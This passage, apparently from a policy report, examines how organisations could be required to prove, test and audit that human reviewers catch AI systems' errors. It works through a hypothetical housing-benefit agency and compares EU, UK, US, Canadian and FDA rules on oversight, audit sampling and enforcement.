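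Unlike a carmaker, an employer can also choose and train its overseers, but training may help less than employers hope. Sixty of the 76 Volvo drivers had received detailed classroom instruction about the system's limits, and the researchers concluded that explicit instructions had not prevented the crashes. The employer's greater advantage is that it can change the job of anyone who misses too many planted errors.

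A driver is usually the only overseer in the car, but a department can send important files to a second officer. The second officer should judge them without seeing the first officer's conclusion. Otherwise, the second may assume the first has caught any error, much as the drivers assumed the car would brake.

In other ways, drivers are better placed than caseworkers. They can see the road for themselves, and on a public road their own lives are at risk. If they miss an obstacle and crash, somebody will probably investigate. When a caseworker approves a false summary, the applicant bears the harm, and the department may never learn of the mistake.

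## Making the case for human review before a system is used

A law could require any organisation that counts human review as a safeguard to explain in writing, before it uses an AI system, why it expects the reviewers to catch the system's errors. Green's report for public agencies is one version of this. The document would describe the errors the organisation expects, the reviewers' task, their time per case, the information they have apart from the system's output, and their test results. It would also cover the harm that will remain despite review and a fallback in case review stops working.

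Some parts of this argument are easy to get wrong. For example, an organisation whose staff review only the cases that the system marks as uncertain would have to show that the system marks its own errors, which many systems don't do. Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* cites the EDPS's example of Babylon Health's symptom checker, used in Britain's National Health Service, which failed to detect heart attacks and attributed a breast lump to "hysteria".

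The reviewers' information must also come from outside the system, because the system's explanation of its own output may repeat the misreading of the file that produced it. Spatola cites a Stanford analysis that found explanations reduce over-reliance only under certain conditions, especially when using the explanation is easier than doing the task unaided and users have a reason to scrutinise the output.

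### A specimen for a benefits agency

In this imaginary example, an AI system reads claims for a housing benefit and recommends paying or refusing each one. Caseworkers review every recommended refusal, and the agency wants to count this review as its safeguard against refusing people who qualify. A regulator has decided that a wrongful refusal does five times as much harm as a wrongful payment, and that no more than 4,000 wrongful refusals may remain after review for every 100,000 the system recommends.

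| Part | The agency's entry |
|---|---|
| Errors expected | Senior officers rechecked 2,000 recommended refusals and found 160 wrong, or 8% (95% confidence interval 6.9% to 9.3%). The system will recommend about 100,000 refusals a year, about 8,000 of them wrong. |
| Task | One of 80 caseworkers confirms each refusal or changes it to a payment, and gives a reason. No manager has to approve the change. |
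| Time per case | 12 minutes, with about six cases a day for each caseworker. |
| Independent information | The claimant's original documents, tax records, and a phone call to the claimant. |
| Test results | Thirty caseworkers, chosen at random, each reviewed 125 copies of closed files over four weeks. Ten of each 125 recommendations were wrong. The caseworkers caught 210 of the 300 errors (70%) and wrongly changed 104 of the 3,450 correct refusals (3%). |
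| Comparison | Another 30 caseworkers judged the same files without the system, at 35 minutes each. They refused 105 of the 300 claims that qualified (35%), against 90 (30%) with the system. |
| Remaining harm | About 2,400 wrongful refusals and 2,760 wrongful payments a year. Claimants can appeal. |
| Fallback | Within five working days, caseworkers go back to deciding without the system. The agency has reserved money for the extra staff. |

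The 70% may be partly luck, so the regulator should use the low end of its range. Each caseworker was tested on ten errors, so with the correlation of 0.1 assumed earlier, the 300 results are equivalent to about 158 independent ones. The agency can then be 95% confident that the detection rate is above about 64%. If the caseworkers catch only 64% of errors and the system is wrong 9.3% of the time, about 3,350 wrongful refusals remain, which is still under the ceiling. Review also does far more good than harm, reducing expected harm by 63% at the regulator's ratio.

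The comparison with caseworkers working alone is less conclusive. The five-point improvement could be due to chance, and the system might raise the share of qualifying claimants who are refused. The agency can be 95% confident only that any increase is no more than about 4 points. Someone has to decide whether to accept that risk in return for saving 38,000 hours of work a year.

The agency should also break down its results by the kind of error:

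| Kind of error | Errors in the test | Caught | Expected misses a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income counted wrongly | 120 | 102 (85%) | 480 |
| Document overlooked | 105 | 73 (70%) | 850 |
| Exception to the rules ignored | 45 | 17 (38%) | 750 |
| Invented fact | 30 | 18 (60%) | 320 |

Exceptions that the system ignored account for 15% of its errors but 31% of the errors that overseers missed. The regulator could approve the arrangement on condition that the claim form asks about these exceptions and that caseworkers decide the affected claims without a recommendation from the system.

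The two groups of caseworkers would spend about 2,900 hours on the test, less than a tenth of the hours the system saves in its first year. An agency with only 5,000 recommended refusals a year would save about 1,900 hours in that time, less than the test takes, so it would need to share the work with similar agencies. The test probably overstates how many errors caseworkers will catch later, because they know they are trying out a new system. Approval should therefore be provisional until there are results from ordinary work.

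### The AI Act's testing and assessment duties

Article 9 of the AI Act, on risk management, may provide a legal basis for such a test. It requires testing to ensure that a high-risk system complies with all the requirements in the same section of the Act, including effective human oversight. The provider must test the system before it reaches the market, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". Together, these rules could oblige a provider to set a rate at which overseers must catch errors and test them against it. In its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the European Commission promises further guidelines on complying with the high-risk requirements, which could settle whether this reading is right.

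Even on this reading, Article 9 would require less than the specimen. The provider chooses the thresholds. The article also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information, so it would not cover an agency that gives its caseworkers three minutes per file. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", but for most Annex III systems the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself.

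*Article 27* requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. For human review, they need to provide only "a description of the implementation of human oversight measures". The benefits agency could copy the "task" row of its specimen and leave out the test. It would have to send the results of its assessment to the market surveillance authority, but the article does not require the authority to approve them. CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), from a Spanish consumer organisation, criticises the duty for its limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards.

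The harmonised standard may require more. Human oversight now has its own draft, prEN 18229-3. In December 2025, the *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, still referred to a single draft covering logging, transparency and oversight. The contents list in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the edition from DIN, Germany's standards body, includes reaction times, overload, limits on residual risk and "Testing for automation bias". The clause on testing is less than a page long, and no heading mentions a pass mark or a detection rate.

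A single pass mark would fit this standard badly. *AI trustworthiness framework*, from the British standards body BSI, describes the standard as not specific to any sector and mainly for organisations that put systems on the market. A related draft on risk management may be more useful. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), from the European trade union confederation ETUC, reports that the draft contains methods for determining whether a set of measures achieves an acceptable level of risk. An auditor could apply these methods to human review.

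Public consultation on the oversight draft closed on 7 October 2026, according to DIN. Any requests for a pass mark may not be addressed for a long time, because the standards bodies decided in 2025 that they could skip the final vote on AI standards that do well in consultation. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that they would then deal with comments in the next version.

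### Human involvement as a way out of data-protection rules

Data-protection law gives organisations a reason to claim that their human reviewers play a meaningful role. The GDPR restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a decision with meaningful human involvement falls outside the restriction. In their guidelines, the European data-protection authorities expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data. They also advise organisations to record the degree of human involvement in their impact assessments. Such a record describes the review but doesn't measure its results. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation text from the Dutch data-protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, quotes a complaint that court precedents are scarce.

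The United Kingdom uses the same idea but attaches different consequences to it. Since 5 February 2026, it has allowed most solely automated decisions if the organisation provides safeguards (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, reviewers are meaningfully involved if they take an active and genuine part before the decision takes effect and have the authority to change it. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, notes evidence that organisations implement this inconsistently (*ADM impact assessment*, 2026).

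The British approach has one advantage if organisations must prove that human review works. An organisation that cannot show that its reviewers catch errors can often admit that the decision is automated, and give people the right to contest it and ask for human intervention. Where the law bans automated decisions, the same organisation has a strong reason to pretend that a human makes the decision.

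California's privacy agency completed its rules on automated decisions in September 2025, and businesses that use the technology for significant decisions must comply from January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They don't apply to a business if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. This test is more precise than "meaningful", but it sets no standard for how many errors the reviewer must catch.

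### Rules for government agencies

American federal agencies have to do more before they start using an AI system. In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, Friedler and Selbst (2026) trace the requirements to a decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academia. The Biden administration issued the first memorandum. The Trump administration replaced it with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, by the director of the White House budget office (Vought, 2025).

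For "high-impact" uses, an agency must run tests that reflect expected real-world outcomes. It must also write an impact assessment that compares the expected benefit with its existing process, using specific metrics or qualitative analysis. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk. The agency must safely stop any use that does not comply with the minimum practices.

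Much of the specimen would fit into this assessment. But M-25-21 requires only that operators receive "sufficient" training and assessment and that human oversight be "suitable". An agency could therefore test the AI system thoroughly without planting errors to test its staff. Its chief AI officer can also waive a requirement that would increase risks overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The agency must publish a summary of each waiver and the reasons for it, to the extent the law allows.

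Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to most federal departments, including the one that refused Kémy Adé. It covers systems that assist an official's judgement as well as those that replace it. For each system, the department fills in a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which assigns one of four impact levels, and publishes the result. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision. The directive also requires experts to review higher-impact systems. Their review could examine how well officers catch errors, but the directive doesn't require this.

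### How makers of medical devices test their users

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks for evidence much closer to the specimen. Its 2016 guidance on human factors, the study of how people use equipment, describes a validation test for devices whose misuse could cause serious harm:

1. The maker lists the critical tasks, meaning those where a mistake or omission could seriously harm someone.
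2. It recruits at least 15 people from each distinct group of intended users, such as nurses or patients.
3. The participants receive the training that real users would get. They then use the final version of the device in realistic conditions, without help.
4. Observers record mistakes, near misses and difficulties, and ask the participants what went wrong.
5. The maker traces each problem to its cause. It then changes the design, instructions or training, or explains why the remaining risk is acceptable.

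The FDA can examine the results before it allows the device onto the market. It sets no general pass mark and wants makers to analyse the cause and potential harm of each mistake. That suits a test meant to find design faults, but 15 participants are too few to estimate reliably how often people fail. If all 15 succeed at a task, the maker can be 95% confident only that more than 82% of similar users would succeed. A problem that affects one user in ten would not show up in about a fifth of such tests.

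A maker of an AI diagnostic tool could list "reject a wrong diagnosis" as a critical task, and the rest of the procedure would then apply, though the guidance does not tell makers to plant wrong diagnoses. For software that marks suspicious areas on medical images, the FDA also recommends studies in which doctors read the same images with and without it. These studies measure how well the doctor and the software perform together, but overall accuracy can hide lost corrections, as it did in Shi and colleagues' experiment.

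| Rule | What it asks about human review | Form | Who judges first |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 9 | Tests against thresholds set in advance, possibly including oversight | Measured result, if the broad reading is right | Usually the provider |
| AI Act, Article 27 | How the deployer will implement oversight | Description | The deployer |
| Draft standard prEN 18229-3 | Testing for automation bias, among other measures | Process, with no pass mark in the headings | Usually the provider |
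| EU and UK data-protection law | A reviewer with real influence and authority | Description and process | The organisation |
| California's 2025 rules | A reviewer who understands, analyses and can change the decision | Process | The business |
| M-25-21 | Trained and assessed operators, "suitable" oversight | Process, with measured results for the system | The agency |
| Canada's directive | A human final decision at the two highest impact levels | Process | The department, with expert review |
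| FDA human-factors guidance | How representative users perform critical tasks | Measured result, without a general pass mark | The maker, then the FDA |

### Who should judge the justification

In most of these arrangements, the organisation that wants to use or sell the AI judges its own case first. It knows the work best and can decide quickly, but it also wants approval. M-25-21's internal reviewer partly addresses this problem by giving comments to the official who accepts the risk, though that official can overrule the reviewer.

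A regulator can refuse permission and compare figures from different agencies. If agencies have no duty to seek approval, the regulator may have to question them after the system is in use. In August 2025, for example, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025) urged the Dutch tax administration to plan a check of its automated selection tools against the GDPR. The drawback of advance approval is delay, particularly if the regulator has few staff who know how to run experiments on people.

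An independent testing body could supply those skills. If the organisation chooses and pays the tester, however, a lenient tester will get more work. The regulator could avoid this by assigning testers and charging the organisation for their work.

People who claim benefits bear most of the harm from wrongful refusals. They can say whether 2,400 wrongful refusals a year are acceptable, even if they may not want to check confidence intervals. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (2023) argues that such judgements need civic legitimacy, with guidance or involvement from regulators and meaningful input from those affected.

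Ideally, the regulator would set the harm ratio and the ceiling on remaining errors after public consultation. An assigned tester would measure the overseers' performance, and the regulator would approve or reject the justification. For lower-risk uses, the organisation could rely on its own judgement, provided it published the results.

EU countries may be free to start by requiring this proof from their own agencies. According to Gill-Pedro, a legal scholar at Lund University, EU law does not govern a public authority's decision to assess impact more deeply than Article 27 requires, so providers cannot challenge that decision under internal market rules. If so, a national government could tell its benefits agency to add test results to its description of human oversight.

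### Model wording and two ways round it

A duty based on the specimen could read:

> An organisation may count human review as a safeguard only if the regulator has approved its justification for that review. It counts human review as a safeguard if it relies on a person to prevent or correct an AI system's errors, tells others that a person does so, or uses human involvement to meet or avoid a legal requirement, whatever it calls the person's role or the system's role. The justification must state the expected errors; the reviewers' task, time, authority and independent information; the rates at which they detect errors and override correct outputs; the remaining harm; and a fallback with the staff to run it. The organisation must test randomly chosen reviewers under normal working conditions, using errors that match the system's own in kind, proportion and difficulty. The regulator chooses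 half of these errors, and the organisation may not see that half in advance. The organisation must register every test before it begins and report every result, separately for each serious kind of error. The regulator may approve the justification only if the results show, with 95% confidence, that the review meets the pass mark for that use. Without approval, the organisation must treat the system's outputs as unreviewed for every legal purpose.

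The benefits agency might try to avoid the test by calling its reviewers advisers, whose comments the system's managers may accept or ignore. If the agency still relies on those comments to catch errors, paragraph 2 applies. If it does not, the refusals count as automated decisions under paragraph 7, and the agency would have to meet the rules for such decisions or stop issuing the refusals.

The agency could instead claim that the system merely advises and the caseworker decides. M-25-21 could support this claim because a use is high-impact only if the output serves as "a principal basis" for the decision, although human oversight does not by itself exempt a system. If a use is presumed to be high-impact, an official must state in writing that it is not, and the agency must publish a summary. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026)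 are stricter. A provider cannot avoid the high-risk class just by requiring human involvement or by splitting one system into parts that look harmless, though it can still claim an exemption for a merely preparatory task.

Under the model clause, the agency would gain nothing from winning the argument that its system only advises, because the agency relies on the caseworker to catch bad advice. If the system's influence matters for another law, an inspector can measure it by giving some caseworkers a file with a recommendation to refuse and others the same file with a recommendation to pay. If their decisions differ widely, the system is doing more than advising.

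Testing only easy cases would be the more tempting way to evade the requirement. In the specimen, the caseworkers caught 85% of the income errors but only 38% of the ignored exceptions. An agency that planted only income errors could report 85% instead of 70% without saying anything false. Paragraph 4 prevents this by requiring the right mix of errors, and paragraph 5 reveals a weak result that the average would hide.

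An agency could still choose the easiest errors of each kind for its half of the test, but the regulator's half provides a check. With 150 errors in each half, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 10 percentage points between the two detection rates, so a larger gap would suggest that the agency had picked easy errors. The agency could also repeat the test until it passed, so it has to register every attempt. A team whose true detection rate is exactly at the pass mark has about a 5% chance of passing a single test, but a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten.

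The clause is weakest on errors nobody knows about. The regulator and the agency both draw their test cases from known mistakes, and a new system may make others once it is in use.

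## Auditing oversight while the system is in use

A test before launch shows how reviewers perform with one version of a system during the weeks of the test. Afterwards, providers update the system, caseloads grow, and reviewers get used to accepting its output.

An upgrade that makes errors rarer can make human review harmful on balance, especially if reviewers also catch a smaller share of the errors that remain. Suppose the imaginary housing-benefit agency's system improves so that 1% of its recommended refusals are wrong instead of 8%, while the caseworkers' detection rate falls from 70% to 55% and they still overturn 3% of correct refusals. For every 100,000 recommended refusals, they would prevent 550 wrongful refusals and make 2,970 wrongful payments. At the regulator's ratio of five to one, preventing 550 wrongful refusals offsets only 2,750 wrongful payments, so the review would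 do slightly more harm than good.

An update can also change reviewers' workload even if it barely changes accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of cases with one system and 29.6% with the other. An organisation that switched from the second system to the first would have to review about a third more cases, and without new staff, each reviewer would have less time per case.

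Outdated beliefs about the error rate may also weaken oversight. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), reviewers checked drafts that were wrong 30% of the time. All 40 reviews included at least one lookup in the source data when the researchers gave the true rate, but 29 of 40 included none when they gave it as 3%. The experiment did not examine how people search for rare errors, so it is weak evidence about office staff. Still, a caseworker who remembers a low error rate from launch training could check too little after an update that raises it.

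### Which records to keep

An auditor who examines a decision months later has to know what the overseer saw at the time. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* (Phiri, 2026), a post on a European Commission discussion site, gives the example of a doctor who overrides a confident AI recommendation. Many hospitals could later show that the override happened, but far fewer could show which model version made the recommendation or what else was on the screen. A reply from Royce Priem adds that the software has to record some facts at the moment of decision, such as whether the doctor could still stop the action, because nobody can reconstruct them afterwards.

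For each case, an organisation should therefore keep:

- the input and the system's output as the overseer saw them, with any confidence score and the model version;
- the decision, whether it could still take effect, and the reason for any override;
- when the overseer opened and closed the case, which source documents they opened, and how many other cases were waiting;
- any error that came to light later, with its date and severity.

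The last item is easy to forget because another department often handles appeals. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a similar record for work that AI systems do inside AI companies. For each output, the company would note whether a person had reviewed it, how much AI had helped with the review, and whether any defect surfaced during review, after it, or only once the output was in use. Recording when defects surfaced would separate those that review caught from those it missed.

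Records of which documents a reviewer opened are most useful when they show that the reviewer opened none. In the *Counting the Bandages* experiment, all 20 reviews that opened a line exposing the error corrected the figure, and all 16 wrong figures that went uncorrected came from reviews that opened no such line.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes that auditors count the missing fields in decision records. An auditor could go further and score a sampled case without a usable record as a missed error, so that an office with poor results would not benefit from losing its records.

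### Two offices with the same override rate

Many organisations already log overrides, and the log produces an obvious statistic, the share of outputs that overseers change. Suppose that two immigration offices each review 10,000 outputs, of which 400 are wrong, and that each changes 300 of them:

| | North office | South office |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 3% | 3% |
| Errors corrected | 280 of 400 (70%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |
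| Correct decisions spoiled | 20 of 9,600 (0.2%) | 260 of 9,600 (2.7%) |
| Wrong decisions after review | 140 | 620 |

The north office removes nearly two thirds of the errors. The south office leaves applicants worse off than they would be with no review, since the system alone would have made 400 wrong decisions. An auditor could not distinguish the two offices by their override rates alone.

Real overseers also override for reasons unrelated to errors. Many of the Polish job advisers treated the computer's category as final, while others adjusted it to suit the job seeker's expectations, according to HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018). Deference keeps the override rate low however many errors the algorithm makes, and adjusting a category to please a job seeker raises the rate without necessarily correcting an error.

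*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends examining the quality of overrides, near misses, and whether reviewers were able to change outcomes. Overrides are fairly easy to check. Experts can re-examine the 300 decisions that each office changed and count how many of the changes were right. But this does not reveal the errors that the office approved.

### Estimating missed errors from a random sample

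The missed errors are among the 9,700 outputs that each office approved. An auditor can estimate their number by drawing 1,000 approvals at random from each office and having experts decide those files from scratch. The experts should not know what the overseer decided, so the auditor mixes in some files where the overseer changed the output.

In the north office, the experts would find about 12 errors in 1,000 approvals. Each sampled approval represents 9.7 approvals, which gives an estimate of 116 missed errors:

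Detection rate = errors corrected ÷ (errors corrected + errors missed) = 280 ÷ (280 + 116) = 71%

They would find about 37 errors in the south office, which gives 359 missed errors and a detection rate of 40 ÷ (40 + 359), or 10%. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 58% to 82% for the north office and 8% to 14% for the south, so the audit would clearly distinguish the two. A sample of 100 would be too small. They would expect to find about one error in the north office and four in the south, and the north office's sample would contain none 29% of the time.

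The experts make mistakes too, and their false alarms matter most when errors are rare. If they wrongly marked 1% of the north office's correct approvals as errors, they would add about ten false errors to the 12 real ones, and the estimated detection rate would drop from 71% to 57%. A second expert should therefore confirm every alleged error. To estimate how many errors the experts miss, the auditor can plant some in their sample. If they catch 40 of the 50 planted errors, the auditor divides the number of real errors they found by 0.8.

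*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* uses comparable precautions in a study of clinical AI. The physicians who judge each case do not see which system produced it, and a senior reviewer checks a random 10% of the judgements that would not otherwise get a senior review. The study also samples different groups of cases at different rates and weights the results accordingly. An employer could do the same by rechecking 400 of 8,000 low-scoring job applicants and 400 of the other 2,000, then counting each error in the first group as 20 and each error in the second as 5.

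Such groups matter because overseers may review some outputs carefully and others hardly at all. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, on automated recruitment tools, reports that employers could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. Managers considered the high scorers but often seemed unlikely to look at the answers of low scorers. An audit that sampled only successful candidates would have missed this lack of review.

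### When a reversal is not a missed error

Between October 2013 and August 2015, a computer program used by the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency identified supposed benefit fraud and assessed penalties, in some cases with staff involvement. In one of the largest rechecks of this kind, the agency later re-examined all 62,784 cases in which it had imposed a fraud penalty and the claimant had not appealed. According to the agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), it reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that had gone to an investigator.

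The 44% proves that a human investigator was no guarantee of a sound finding. It does not mean that investigators overlooked an error in 44% of their files. An interim report, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), gives the reasons for the first 6,872 reversals of findings with staff involvement:

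| Reason | Share of reversals |
|---|---|
| The agency had averaged wages over a whole quarter, which the US Department of Labor later disallowed | 72% |
| The claimant supplied new information | 15% |
| Information had arrived after the decision | 7.5% |
| The claimant had not been overpaid | 5% |
| The appeals body had sent the case back | 0.5% |

An investigator who followed the agency's practice would have upheld the findings based on averaged wages. Only the 5% without an overpayment, about 340 cases, clearly look like errors that a careful reading of the file might have exposed. An auditor should therefore ask what the overseer could have known at the time, and report bad rules separately from missed errors, because both harm claimants but better reviewers would fix only the missed errors.

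The Michigan figures also cannot be used to calculate a detection rate. The agency rechecked cases that ended in a penalty but not those investigators had cleared, so the figures leave out the errors investigators caught. The gap between 85% and 44% does not measure the benefit of having an investigator either, because the cases sent to investigators may have been different from the start.

### A year's audit and the triggers for a new test

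The housing-benefit agency could run three checks throughout the year. They assume 12 minutes for an ordinary review and 35 minutes for an expert to decide a file without the system:

| Check | Cases a year | What it measures | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors in the ordinary queue | 1,000 | Detection rate | 200 hours |
| Recheck of confirmed refusals | 1,000 | Errors missed | 583 hours |
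| Recheck of changed decisions | 300 | Wrong overrides | 175 hours |

Planting 1,000 errors a year adds about 1% to the caseload, too little to change what caseworkers expect to see. Each quarter's 250 results would measure a detection rate of 70% to within about 6 percentage points.

The agency won approval by showing that the true rate was above 64%, so a quarterly result below 64% is a natural trigger for a full retest. If the true rate were still 70%, chance would trigger a retest in about 3% of quarters. If it had fallen to 60%, the quarterly result would trigger a retest about 88% of the time.

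The recheck of confirmed refusals should find about 26 errors. That would put the yearly total of missed errors between roughly 1,600 and 3,500, below the regulator's ceiling of 4,000. The recheck also helps verify the results from the planted errors, which *Counting the Bandages* warns can overstate how often overseers catch errors.

Some events should trigger a new test before the quarterly figures arrive:

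- The provider changes the model, its instructions or the screen that overseers use.
- The law or the mix of applicants changes.
- The system's error rate leaves the range assumed in the approval, which for this agency was 6.9% to 9.3%.
- The typical review time falls by a fifth, or the queue grows by a fifth.
- More than a quarter of the overseers are new or temporary.
- An appeal exposes a serious kind of error that the test did not include.

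The one-fifth and one-quarter thresholds are rules of thumb, and an agency should adjust them once it has its own data. The agency can detect loss of skill by periodically repeating the unaided test from *Builder, Defender, Breaker*. If caseworkers do worse on it each year, they are losing the knowledge they need to challenge the system.

### What public auditors have examined

Public auditors have begun to examine human review, but they mostly check whether it takes place. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) covers AI scribes, programs that turn a recorded medical consultation into a written note. The province's purchasing agency had tested the products of the 20 vendors it approved. Notes from 12 vendors' products listed a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed, and notes from nine contained made-up information,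 such as a statement that the doctor had found no masses.

Doctors were supposed to review the notes under the guidelines, but the software did not require them to confirm that they had. The auditor recommended making confirmation compulsory. That would prove only that a doctor had clicked a button; in Kémy Adé's case, an officer had confirmed a false job description. The auditor's findings about scribes cover the products and how the province bought them, but do not show how many of the wrong drugs in the notes doctors notice. An auditor could find out by comparing a random sample of confirmed notes with the recordings, where clinics have kept them and patients consent.

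The Netherlands Court of Audit, the country's national audit office, assesses algorithms under five headings: governance and accountability, model and data, privacy, general IT controls, and ethics (*Understanding algorithms*, 2021). When it applied this framework to nine government algorithms, six failed basic requirements (*Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements*, 2022). Human review could come up under governance or ethics, but no heading is devoted to how many errors reviewers catch.

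A British benefits system comes closer to a controlled comparison. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to pick out requests for advance payments that may be fraudulent, and an employee decides each one. According to the DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, staff also receive a random control group of requests. They are not told which requests the model flagged or how risky it rated them, so they cannot defer to its assessment. The department says the model is about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as random selection.

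The comparison can reveal faults in the model. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* quotes the department's finding that the model was more likely to refer claimants aged 35 and over, although staff were less likely to judge those referrals correct. But the comparison assumes that the staff's decisions are correct. If staff wrongly refuse certain kinds of claimants, the model appears right to have flagged them. The department also calls human intervention its ultimate safeguard, so an outside auditor should recheck a sample of staff decisions from both groups.

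### Who holds the test cases, and how offices cheat

A manager whose bonus or reputation depends on the detection rate should not know which cases are planted. A small unit outside the reviewers' chain of command can run the daily checks, as the quality division does in Houston's crime laboratory. The unit should also hide the planted cases from the system's provider, which could otherwise tune its product to them.

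An internal unit still works for the organisation it is assessing, so it may be lenient. A regulator or national audit office could hold some of the test cases and recheck, say, 200 of the year's 1,000 sampled refusals without seeing the unit's conclusions. Because both would judge the same files, comparing their verdicts would show any leniency in individual cases. Outsiders know less about the work and will sometimes be wrong, so the unit should be able to contest individual verdicts, and each dispute should be recorded.

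The Ontario purchase illustrates how a weak test invites cheating. The agency gave every vendor the same two recordings and let them produce the notes offline. Vendors signed a statement that they had not edited the notes, but the auditor pointed out that they could have run the recordings several times or altered the results, and recommended live demonstrations. An office could cheat on an oversight audit in similar ways:

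- **Alerting staff.** A manager who learns the test dates can tell everyone to be careful that week, which is another reason to plant errors all year.
- **Temporary staffing.** An office can move its best reviewers to the tested queue or hire extra people for the test month. Rechecking approvals from the whole previous year defeats this, because the office cannot restaff the past.
- **Chasing a target.** If managers demand an override rate of 3% from reviewers who now change 1%, the reviewers have to find another 200 changes in every 10,000 cases. If they picked them at random from a system that is wrong 4% of the time, they would fix about eight errors and spoil about 192 correct decisions.

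A target for detecting planted errors is harder to meet without actually reviewing cases, but reviewers may learn to look only for the types of error that are planted. The ICO's *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, suggests "mystery shopping", in which the organisation supplies misleading information to test whether reviewers' input is meaningful. Varying these exercises and retiring cases that many people have seen makes it less useful for reviewers to prepare for the tests.

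### Cost

The benefits agency's three checks would take about 960 hours a year, or 2.5% of the 38,000 hours that the system saves, plus the time needed to build the planted cases. The burden is proportionally much heavier for a small office, because the sample size depends mainly on how rare the errors are and hardly at all on the size of the office. According to *Counting the Bandages*, an auditor needs about 3 ÷ q checks without finding an error to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below q. For a rate of 1%, the auditor needs to check about 300 files, whether the office handles 2,000 a year or 200,000.

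An audit can also save money by showing that review is unnecessary. In the same paper, an AI model wrote 140 briefs without an error, which put its error rate below 2.1%. The paper concludes that at those stakes the review could have been skipped, but only because someone had counted the errors.

*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) describes another way to reduce human review. Its method uses the AI system's confidence scores to send people as few decisions as possible, while capping the share of the system's errors that nobody reviews. But the calculation counts every reviewed error as caught. With a cap of 10% and reviewers who catch 70% of the errors they see, 10% of errors would escape without review and reviewers would miss another 27%. An organisation that relied on the cap would still have to measure how many errors its reviewers catch.

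### Surveillance of the overseers

The records needed for an audit also let an employer watch its staff minute by minute. A caseworker may reasonably object to software that logs every document they open and ranks them by speed. The ICO's *What do we need to do if we use monitoring tools* warns that profiling and solely automated decisions could put workers' rights and freedoms at risk. An employer that automatically disciplined reviewers with low scores would subject them to the kind of automated decision that human review is supposed to prevent for applicants.

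Organisations can avoid much of this surveillance, because the most informative checks need the least personal data. To recheck an approval, an auditor needs the file, the system's output and the decision, but not the caseworker's name or speed. Timings and document logs help auditors explain a poor result, so an organisation could collect them for a random sample of cases and delete them after the audit.

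Individual scores are also too unreliable for discipline. With 1,000 planted errors a year among 80 caseworkers, each would see about 12. Even if all 80 had the same underlying catch rate of 70%, about nine would catch half or fewer by chance. Reporting results for teams of ten or more would protect staff from being disciplined for bad luck and give managers the figure they need to judge workloads and training.

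A complete ban on individual results would go too far, though, because one careless reviewer can harm hundreds of people. In its toolkit, the ICO asks organisations to be able to re-review or overturn decisions if there is "one rogue human reviewer". An audit unit could replace reviewers' names with codes and identify a reviewer only after repeated poor results. It would then recheck a larger sample of that person's cases and look at their workload before anyone drew a conclusion. The employer should also rule out punishing reviewers solely for their planted-error scores.

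Reviewers must also be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the system, according to the summary of the regulator's position in Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). Under the same advice, organisations should flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its output. But careful reviewers of an accurate system will also agree with it often, and judging them on their agreement rate alone would push them to invent objections. Employers should therefore recheck a sample of a reviewer's approvals before treating frequent agreement as a fault.

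## Enforcing the duty

If an audit shows that reviewers miss too many errors, someone must be able to make the organisation respond. More serious consequences should require stronger evidence.

| Consequence | Who would apply it | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Order to retest | The regulator | A poor quarterly result, an untested software update, or unusable records |
| Limits on use | The regulator | Low detection of a particular kind of error, such as ignored exceptions |
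| Loss of the legal benefits of human review | A data-protection authority or a court | No valid test result that meets the pass mark |
| Fine | The regulator, subject to appeal | Proof that overseers fall below the mark, or that the organisation skipped or falsified a test |
| Withdrawal of approval | The authority that granted it, as with type approval for cars | Continued failure after a chance to fix it, or a serious immediate risk |
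| Liability for harm | A court | Proof that adequate oversight would have caught the error, and that the error caused the harm |

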